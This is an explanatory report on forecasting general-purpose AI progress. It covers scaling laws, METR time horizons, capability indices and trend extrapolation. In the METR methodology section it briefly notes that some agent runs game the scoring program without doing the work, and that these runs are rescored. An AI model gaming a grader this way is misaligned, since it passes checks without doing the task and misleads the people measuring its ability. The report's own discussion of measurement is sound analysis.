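# Forecasting the path of general-purpose AI over five years and beyond, including the chance that progress stalls or that another approach takes over

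## What general-purpose AI is and which paths it could take

General-purpose AI means systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text and computer code, making pictures, answering questions about law or chemistry, and operating a computer. Most earlier AI programs did one job each, such as playing chess or reading handwritten postcodes. The best-known examples of general-purpose AI today are chat assistants like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with over 100 expert contributors, also includes robot controllers and models that predict the structures of many classes of molecule.

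Forecasting general-purpose AI means estimating what the best systems will be able to do in some future year, and how likely each possibility is. This requires some knowledge of how developers build these systems, because each stage of development is a separate source of progress that could run out.

### How developers build a model

Today's systems run on neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In deep learning, a training program sets the weights automatically. It feeds the network an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Most leading models use a network design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most for the piece being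 processed.

Training starts with pretraining. The developer collects and cleans a vast body of text, code and images, then trains the network to predict the next token, a word or a fragment of one. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but needs further work before it makes a useful assistant.

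Much of that further work is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the score reflects which answers people prefer. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests. These checks cost little and can run millions of times, which is a large part of why AI has improved so quickly in those two fields.

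Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses while answering. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives an answer, and more steps often improve its answers to hard problems. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compared 211 software tasks and 78 hacking exercises and found that the longer a task takes a person, the more tokens a model tends to need to solve it. A test with a fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and can make a model look weaker than it is.

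A developer can improve a system in three ways: train with more compute (the amount of calculation) and more data, find better algorithms that get the same performance for less compute, or make better use of a model that already exists. A forecaster should track these separately, since one can stall while another improves. This may already have happened. When OpenAI published its record of pretraining results in November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure had barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, through reinforcement learning and reasoning. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the research group's general index of AI capabilities jumped by 90% in April 2024,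 during this flat period. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but accepts that it is possible. Either way, pretraining at OpenAI has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

### What a scaling law predicts, and what it leaves out

OpenAI's graph shows pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. This is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in text it had never seen, so it falls as the model's predictions improve.

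A scaling law is a measured regularity in how loss falls as developers scale up. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2020 by Rosenfeld and colleagues, who found the pattern, and Kaplan and colleagues, who named it. The form in most common use is

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the amount of training data. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of real training runs. As N and D grow, the two fractions shrink, and the loss sinks towards e, the part of the data that no model could predict.

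The model-size term shrinks at a regular rate, but each reduction takes many more weights. If α is one third, halving the term takes eight times as many weights, and halving it again takes sixty-four times the original number. Steady gains in loss therefore require multiplying the inputs, which is why so much of AI forecasting is about money, chips and electricity. Better algorithms reduce the inputs needed. The fitted constants apply to one combination of network, data and training method, and a better combination reaches the same loss with fewer resources.

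The formula has no term for what the model can do. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, average uncertainty fell from about 2.7 equally likely next tokens for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 at a loss of 0.76. Nobody could have predicted research mathematics from that change, and Pachocki admits that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. The losses were measured on OpenAI's internal code, so they aren't comparable with another company's.

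Researchers have tried to predict performance on particular tasks from a model's loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. More encouragingly, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that models with the same loss have similar abilities, even when they differ in size or architecture, as long as the mix of training data stays fixed. But the relationship between loss and ability varies greatly from task to task, and on some tasks a lower loss goes with worse performance.

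These findings are compatible. Loss is a decent way to rank models trained on the same data, but a poor way to predict what a further drop in loss will bring. It also misses everything that happens after pretraining, so extrapolating a scaling law forecasts only one of the factors that determine a model's ability. Pachocki notes that step-by-step reasoning raises ability drastically without changing the loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ a lot in performance because of what their developers did to them afterwards.

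### Where AI stands in December 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge found the proof while working with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several separate checking programs had accepted it.

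AI has improved almost as strikingly at software work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's original set of tasks, the time horizon doubled about every four months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with far longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on tasks with checkable answers has continued and that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

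The models' first big weakness is judgement, which shows in work where answers are harder to check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its own researchers considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to work like this, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to show, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction.

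The other weakness is ordinary, messy work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google on their internal AI use to argue that models there handle much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because from June to October the length of internal OpenAI tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. A few months of data from one company is weak evidence for a growth rate. Still, some gap should be expected, since benchmarks tend to use tidy tasks that a machine can grade.

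The most important open question about current systems, for forecasting, is probably whether their mathematical ability will extend to other kinds of work. A model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis might be close to doing nearly any intellectual work, or, as Understanding AI suggests, it might still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Five paths from here

Progress from this point could take five broad paths.

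- Continued growth: the abilities of the best systems keep rising at about their recent rate. For a quantity that doubles, like the time horizon, this means the doubling time stays roughly the same.
- Slowdown: abilities still rise, but clearly more slowly than before.
- Stall: the abilities of the best systems stop rising for years. A quiet six months between releases doesn't count.
- Acceleration: the rate of improvement itself goes up and stays up, for instance because AI does more and more of the research that produces better AI.
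- Replacement: another core technical approach overtakes the present one at the frontier. The present approach here means large pretrained neural networks, improved by reinforcement learning and inference compute.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD paper published in February, judged the first four paths (stalling, slowing, continuing and accelerating progress) all plausible up to 2030. The evidence for acceleration has grown since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation inside the company. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic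 using AI to speed up its own development?* reported. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It is also unclear whether the higher rate will last, since it covers only one year at one company.

A forecaster who expects AI to keep improving at the same rate is predicting enormous change. If a time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year and more than 30,000-fold in five. Even if growth slowed markedly from that rate, AI could be far more capable in 2031 than it is now.

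Replacement differs from the other four paths because it concerns which technology leads, not how fast AI progresses, so it can occur alongside any of them. If large pretrained networks stopped improving in 2029 and a different kind of system surpassed them in 2030, a forecast that the present approach would stall would be right, but a forecast that AI would stall would be wrong, or at best right for a year. People who argue that today's methods will stop improving often conclude that AI as a whole will stall, but that conclusion also assumes that no other approach will be ready to take over. Replacement could also happen while the old approach is still improving, if the new one is better or cheaper.

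### How deep a replacement could go

People also mean very different things by a new approach. The mildest version is a new architecture, where a different neural network design replaces the transformer but developers still pretrain it on masses of data and then apply reinforcement learning. If the finding in *Small-Scale Experiments* carries over to the largest models, this change would mainly affect how much compute it takes to reach a given loss, and users might not notice it. It hardly counts as replacement under the definition above, since only the architecture changes.

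A new way of training would be a deeper change. The system would still be a neural network, but it would no longer be trained mainly to predict a huge, fixed body of data. It might, for example, learn mostly from its own experience and keep learning while in use. Today's scaling laws would then be a poor guide, because researchers fitted them to the old kind of training.

The deepest change would be a shift from deep learning to another approach. The reverse has happened before. For decades much of AI research relied on symbolic methods, in which people write explicit rules for a program to follow, and deep learning then succeeded at many tasks where those methods had struggled. A return to rule-based systems, or a method nobody has thought of yet, would break nearly every trend that forecasters now extend. The boundary between approaches is blurry because they can be combined. A mathematician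 working with a neural network produced the Riemann proof, but the programs that checked it apply exact logical rules.

A 30% chance that current AI is replaced by 2035 means very little unless the forecaster specifies how much of the current approach would be replaced. The estimate could be cautious if it refers to a new architecture, but wildly high if it refers to the end of deep learning.

### Ability and adoption

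All five paths describe ability, meaning what the best systems can do when someone uses them well. Adoption, meaning how many people and firms use AI and for what, can change at a different rate from ability for years. If abilities stalled tomorrow, use would probably keep spreading for a long time as businesses worked out how to use the systems they already had. Abilities could also improve quickly while hospitals, courts and factories change slowly.

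Adoption so far has been quick and very uneven. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. In some countries more than half the population used AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably still below 10%. Sales figures and user counts are therefore weak evidence of whether the technology itself is still improving, though they matter indirectly because revenue helps pay for the next round of training.

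### The order of the work

A sound forecast starts by defining the question and the measure, since "will AI stall?" can't be answered without specifying which abilities, by what test and for how long. The forecaster then extends existing trends, checks whether money, chips, power and data can keep up with them, and estimates how much AI is speeding up its own development. The case for stagnation is worth testing only after these steps, using earlier slowdowns and the proposed limits of the present approach, followed by the case that another approach will take over. The forecaster consults other people's forecasts late, to correct an independent estimate rather than to replace it. Finally, the forecaster turns all of this into probabilities and makes plans that would still work if those probabilities are wrong.

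## Choosing the question and the measure

Two people can argue for years about whether AI will plateau and both believe they were right, because neither said what would count as a plateau. To make a question about the future possible to settle, a forecaster has to specify an event, a date, a test that would detect the event, and someone to judge the result.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast of this kind in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The longest at the time was about five hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and by early March Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. Because the forecast gave specific numbers,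 Cotra could see the error ten months before the deadline. A prediction that AI would "improve a lot" in 2026 could hardly have been wrong, so nobody would have learned anything from it.

### Three questions inside one

The event is usually the hardest part to choose. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods from the research organisation RAND, separates three targets: capability (ability), deployment (adoption) and societal transformation (how much the economy and society change as a result). According to the review, much of the apparent disagreement about AGI comes from people forecasting different targets, though a good deal remains even among people who share a definition and look at the same data.

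"Will AI plateau?" could refer to any of the three, so it needs at least three replacements:

- Capability: will the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one number, be less than five points higher on December 31, 2029 than on December 31, 2027? Epoch AI, which publishes the index, is the judge.
- Deployment: will the share of US businesses that report using AI be no higher in December 2029 than in December 2027? The judge is the US Census Bureau, through its regular survey of businesses.
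- Transformation: will US labour productivity grow by less than 2% a year on average from 2028 through 2032? The judge is the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

These questions could easily get different answers. Only the first is about a stall in the abilities of the best systems, and its threshold is strict. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. By comparison, a gain of under five points in two years would be close to a standstill. The third question is the weakest test of AI, since a recession or a change in energy prices could decide it.

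Each question also needs to specify details such as whether unreleased models count. The Indian Express reported that the models behind Anthropic's recent speed-up were internal, so a question limited to public models could miss a year of progress.

The question should also say what happens if the judge changes the test, either by naming a version or by stating that the judge's newest version applies. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated older models. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the figure for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models hadn't changed. If a forecaster had bet on GPT-5's successor reaching 200 minutes, that target would have gone from above GPT-5's own estimate to below it.

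Sarma and colleagues also want questions that bear on decisions. They suggest that planners agree in advance on triggers for rethinking their assumptions, such as AI completing a multiweek software project on its own, or AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first is close to something a judge could rule on, but the second isn't, because there is no agreed way to measure how much of AI research has been automated.

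### Single tests and combined indices

The simplest measure is a score on one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces scores on a famous benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from history to genetics. Random guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 got 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 later got 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 got 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. The test had saturated, meaning the best models' scores were all too close to the maximum to show which model was better.

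A forecaster who used MMLU to judge whether AI would plateau after GPT-4 would have concluded by 2025 that it had. But METR estimates that, over roughly the same period, the length of software tasks the best models could complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 4 minutes to about 3 hours, measured by how long the tasks take people.

Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a benchmark chosen today may stop measuring progress before a five-year forecast ends. They also warn of contamination, where test questions or answers end up in a model's training data and the model can score well from memory. Keeping questions private or replacing them every month helps, but a long-range forecast shouldn't rely on any one benchmark.

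The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round saturation by linking many benchmarks together. Epoch AI fits a statistical model of the form

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the ability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to ability. The fit estimates all of these at once from a large table of results. An easy benchmark ties old models to middling ones and a hard benchmark ties middling ones to new ones, so the index can compare two models that never sat the same test. As a rough guide to the units, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points go with a doubling of the 80% time horizon.

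The index still reflects whatever its benchmarks have in common, including a bias toward tidy tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic and OpenAI also have their own versions, and OpenAI's shows growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That figure isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 14, since the two cover different periods, but a question that says only "the capabilities index" could lead to a dispute later over which version applies.

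Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. Claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall require a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, and no such scale exists for AI ability. A one-point gain might be trivial in one part of the range and enormous in another. This seems right, but it affects some questions far more than others. An index with uneven units can usually still rank models correctly, so it can support "the best model of 2029 is hardly better than the best of 2027" much more firmly than "progress is half as fast as it was".

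### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure AI ability in units that mean something outside AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explained that METR chose task length because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the knowledge or skill needed for each step.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. Where it has no reliable timing, it uses an estimate.

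Then the AI agent makes six attempts at each task, within a limit on time and tokens. METR's staff look for cheating, such as a run that games the scoring program without doing the work, and rescore those attempts. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. It can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

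where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h divided by 4^(1/β). If β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is only a tenth of the 50% one.

The choice of success threshold greatly affects how capable AI appears. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026, agents working on real research tasks inside the company had a success rate of 46% on tasks needing two to four hours of human work and 35% on tasks needing four to eight. A curve of the shape METR uses, drawn through the middle of those two ranges, gives a 50% success rate at a little over two hours and an 80% success rate at about 16 minutes, and it would be accurate to report either time.

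The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, though it is often misread as the length of time an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

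### Why one model's range ran from 5 to 66 hours

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to one half, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours. Estimating the horizon requires failures as well as successes. Successes on five-hour tasks show that the horizon is probably at least that long, but only failures on longer tasks can rule out 60 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. The longest task took people about 30 hours, so the top of the interval is well above the length of any task in the set.

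With so few unsolved tasks, each one strongly affects the estimate. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed an earlier estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the enlarged set. In May 2026 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

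Cotra's forecast named a quantity, a date and a judge, but the test in use at the time couldn't have distinguished 24 hours from 15 or 40. A better version would specify whether the central estimate or the lower end of the interval has to reach 24 hours, and would require a minimum number of tasks longer than that. Such tasks are expensive. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000 at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, and few experienced programmers can take a month off to do it.

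### Objections to the tasks, the people and the scale

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Part of his case comes from METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A program scores the tasks, they involve no other people or agents, a single mistake rarely ruins them, and their environment changes little during the work. In its original study, METR rated its longer tasks for "messiness", and no model tested succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

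The gap between tidy and messy work remains, though those models are long out of date. Naam estimates that, at 80% success, benchmark-based projections give task lengths 33 times longer than agents manage inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than they manage at Google. METR accepts much of this. It defines a two-hour task by what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time, because an employee who knows the project would often be faster. It also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work.

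Witkin's other main criticism concerns the human timings. The team behind most of the tasks recruited its 140 engineers mainly through METR employees' professional networks. METR's original study used 286 successful attempts on 97 of those tasks, or about three per task, which is too few people, from too narrow a group, to represent the world's programmers. The engineers were also paid by the hour, which rewards working slowly, although they could earn bonuses for speed.

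Witkin's objection seriously weakens a claim like "AI can do a day's work" but, on present evidence, does much less damage to a claim about how fast the horizon is growing. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because if all the human times are too long by the same proportion, every model's horizon is too long by that proportion and the growth rate doesn't change. The trend could still be distorted if METR put stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

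In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the tasks but reject human time as the scale, arguing that it depends on too many things. Counting the words in a passage takes longer if the passage is longer, and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for years while Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon. With a different but equally reasonable set of tasks, GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes might have been 30 seconds or 20 minutes.

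METR's best defence of measuring tasks by human time is that, on its tasks, human time strongly predicts whether a model succeeds. METR also excludes work that splits into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time, letting the data determine the shape of the relationship. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes but climbs steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Human time is a usable scale, but on at least one stretch of it, progress looks faster than it was.

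Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% reliability a low bar and points out that METR's tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could spoil the result. Both are right, and the threshold should depend on the use. A 50% success rate would be disastrous for payroll but very useful for finding proofs, if a program can throw out the bad ones.

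METR's November 2026 update addresses some of this. Besides the longer tasks, Kinniment and colleagues added some that require judgement, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. METR's researchers scored the AI-designed tests themselves, Newsroom America reported. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of AI hype, welcomed the change but thought much more work was needed. Human scoring brings the test closer to real research, though it is slower and the graders can disagree. As a result of the update, "the METR time horizon" now refers to different tasks than it did in the spring.

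### Real work, money and loss

Another option is to test AI on work that somebody paid for. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in 2025, uses projects that human freelancers completed for clients in fields such as design, architecture and video. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its result as at least as good as the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects that pass.

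This index is much harder to dismiss as a toy, but its freelance projects come with a written brief, and a large part of most jobs is working out what the brief should be. The pass mark also misses partial progress, because an agent that does nine tenths of a project well scores the same as one that does nothing. Scores could stay near zero for a long time while abilities improved, then rise sharply, and a forecaster who watched only this index would wrongly conclude that progress had stalled and then suddenly taken off.

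Records from inside AI companies are even more realistic. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25% of attempts to write code for running finished models. But employees choose which tasks to give the agents. If they give better agents harder work, the success rate can stay flat while ability rises. OpenAI acknowledges this possibility.

None of these scores includes what the AI costs. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which a person and an AI buy the same improvement for the same money. Below that budget, the AI is better value. In a first trial, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The estimate of what human experts would spend is very rough, so the measure can't yet be used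 to decide whether a forecast was right, but a forecast about deployment needs a measure like it.

Pretraining loss isn't based on a set of exam questions that models can eventually all answer correctly. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI has proposed it as a measure for pacing AI development. It would suit a narrow question about whether pretraining is still improving, but it would be a bad choice for "will AI plateau?" because it leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning, and usually only the company that trained the model can judge the result.

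### How a bad measure gives itself away

A measure usually fails when it stops tracking something else that should move with it. MMLU scores levelled off while models took on far longer software tasks. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test in which AI fixes bugs in real software projects, erred in the other direction by overstating how many fixes were usable. METR's *Notes* reports that the people who maintain those projects would reject roughly half of the recent AI fixes that passed the automatic tests. This is a reason to pick a second measure of a different kind at the start, and to write down how large a disagreement between the two would make the forecaster distrust both.

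A measure can become less reliable as it becomes popular. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time-horizon scores. A company whose reputation depends on a score has a reason to train for the kind of task that raises it, and the score may then rise faster than general ability.

The most annoying failure is when the event happens and people still can't agree that it did. RAND's review, from early 2026, listed an AI completing a multiweek software project as a reason to revise slower forecasts. A few months later, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) described agents that completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but were significantly weaker when the work needed strategic judgement. Someone who expects fast progress can say that RAND's condition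 has plainly been met, while a slower forecaster can reply that it meant ordinary projects, with vague goals and other people involved. One more sentence in the original specifying which projects count and who may help would have prevented that argument.

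## Extending a trend and knowing when it breaks

The simplest way to forecast AI is to take something that has been doubling and assume it will keep doubling. For METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, the formula is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the horizon now, t is the time from now and d is the doubling time. Rearranged, it gives a date for any target, since reaching a horizon of H takes d × log2(H/H0). In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A working month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings above that, so it would arrive after nine and a half months, in September 2027. With a doubling time of seven months it would arrive in mid-2028.

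Errors in the starting horizon, H0, have little effect on the forecast. If the true horizon is only a tenth of 27 hours, every forecast date is 3.3 doublings later, which is one year at the faster rate. Errors in the doubling time, d, matter much more because their effect grows with every month of the forecast.

### One quantity, four doubling times

Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in a March 2025 METR paper and reported that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024. The best models then had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. In January 2026, METR rescored recent models on a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161 days) and 89 days for models released since 2024. The November 2026 figure of 3.6 months, about 110 days, comes from a harder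 set of tasks.

The table starts each line at 27 hours and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in one year | Growth in five years | Horizon after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | models since 2019 | 3.3-fold | 380-fold | 5 working years |
| 131 days | models since 2023 | 7-fold | 16,000-fold | 210 working years |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 10-fold | 100,000-fold | 1,400 working years |
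| 89 days | models since 2024, as of January 2026 | 17-fold | 1.5 million-fold | 20,000 working years |

The 100,000-fold figure can't be taken literally, because the measure would stop being meaningful long before 2031. The figure implies a task of 1,400 working years, which no person does. Organisations do work on that scale by dividing it up, but METR's definition of a task excludes anything that splits into independent pieces. Nobody could time a 1,400-year task or put it in a test either.

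The 380-fold figure extends a trend that has already proved too slow, even though it looks more cautious. Doubling every seven months from 50 minutes in March 2025 gives about six hours in November 2026, but METR measured 27 hours. The two tests used different tasks, though that is unlikely to explain a more than fourfold gap. A five-year task also requires many decisions about what to work on, which current models are weak at, so success on long, checkable tasks may not carry over to it.

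AI's task horizon would pass a full working year in 2030 if it doubles every seven months, or in 2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months. For AI to still be limited to tasks of a few weeks in 2031, growth would have to fall well below the slower of these rates.

### Choosing the window and joining the tests

Much of the spread in the table comes from the fitted line's start date. A line from 2019 averages out more noise, but it treats GPT-2 and a modern reasoning model as products of the same process. Starting in 2024 describes current methods better, but leaves so few models that each can shift the slope a lot. Only 11 models in all of Time Horizon 1.1 had set a new record. A forecaster who tries several start dates and publishes the one with the most exciting result learns very little about the trend.

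There is good reason to start a new trend line when developers are known to have changed how they build models, or when the new line better predicts data that wasn't used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used both reasons in April. It fitted eight kinds of curve to results up to a cutoff date, checked their predictions for the next six months, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated this.

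On three of the four measures, including METR's, progress had clearly sped up. After Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon, two straight lines described the trend best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. There was a sudden jump between the lines, and the slope for reasoning models was two to three times steeper. The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. That test allows five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not been training models for that sort of work. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for the test, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that showed a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics.

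Tests also become too easy for newer models, so a long trend usually has to join results from different tests. METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on its new tasks, partly because they would have needed a different set-up. It joined their old scores to the new series and got a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before. That match is only partly reassuring, because for the years since 2023, which both sets of tasks cover, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones. The trend was steeper on the new tasks because GPT-4 scored lower on them and recent models scored higher. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

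If a new test gives a result twice as high as the old one for the same model, joining the two series adds a doubling that never happened. The best protection is to run several models on both tests and calculate growth within each test separately. Going from 50 minutes in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes five doublings in 20 months, or four months each. That is close to METR's 3.6 months, but it only weakly confirms that figure because the tasks at each end are different.

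### Why an S-curve is hard to see coming

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time and appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. When growth is faster than exponential, the doubling time shrinks and the line bends upwards. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. Nothing real becomes infinite, so a curve like this can only describe growth for a limited period.

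Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the usual argument for expecting the trend to bend upward. A model that has learned to plan and correct its own errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. One reader replied that people don't work like this, since a junior programmer who handles multiweek tasks well isn't necessarily ready to direct a project with a million lines of code. The reply seems right about people, so the upward bend still has to be demonstrated.

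S-shaped growth starts out looking exponential, then slows as it approaches a ceiling. The standard version is the logistic curve,

H(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, m is the moment when the horizon reaches half of K, and r is the early growth rate. Well before m, the curve is almost identical to the exponential E(t) = K × e^(r(t − m)). Dividing one by the other gives

H/E = 1 − H/K

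so the shortfall below the exponential equals the share of the ceiling already reached. At 10% of its ceiling, the horizon is only 10% below the exponential. Its doubling time has stretched by about a ninth, from 3.6 months to 4.

No current test could detect a coming plateau in a single model. According to METR (2026), the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions, and a different but reasonable choice of curve can lower it by up to 35%. The horizon falls below the trend by a factor of two only once it reaches half its ceiling. If the horizon initially doubles every 3.6 months, it takes about 11 months to go from 10% of the ceiling to 50%, so a plateau could go from undetectable to half complete in under a year. Comparing many models helps, because some errors affect all of them alike and don't change the estimated growth rate, but it requires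 waiting for more releases.

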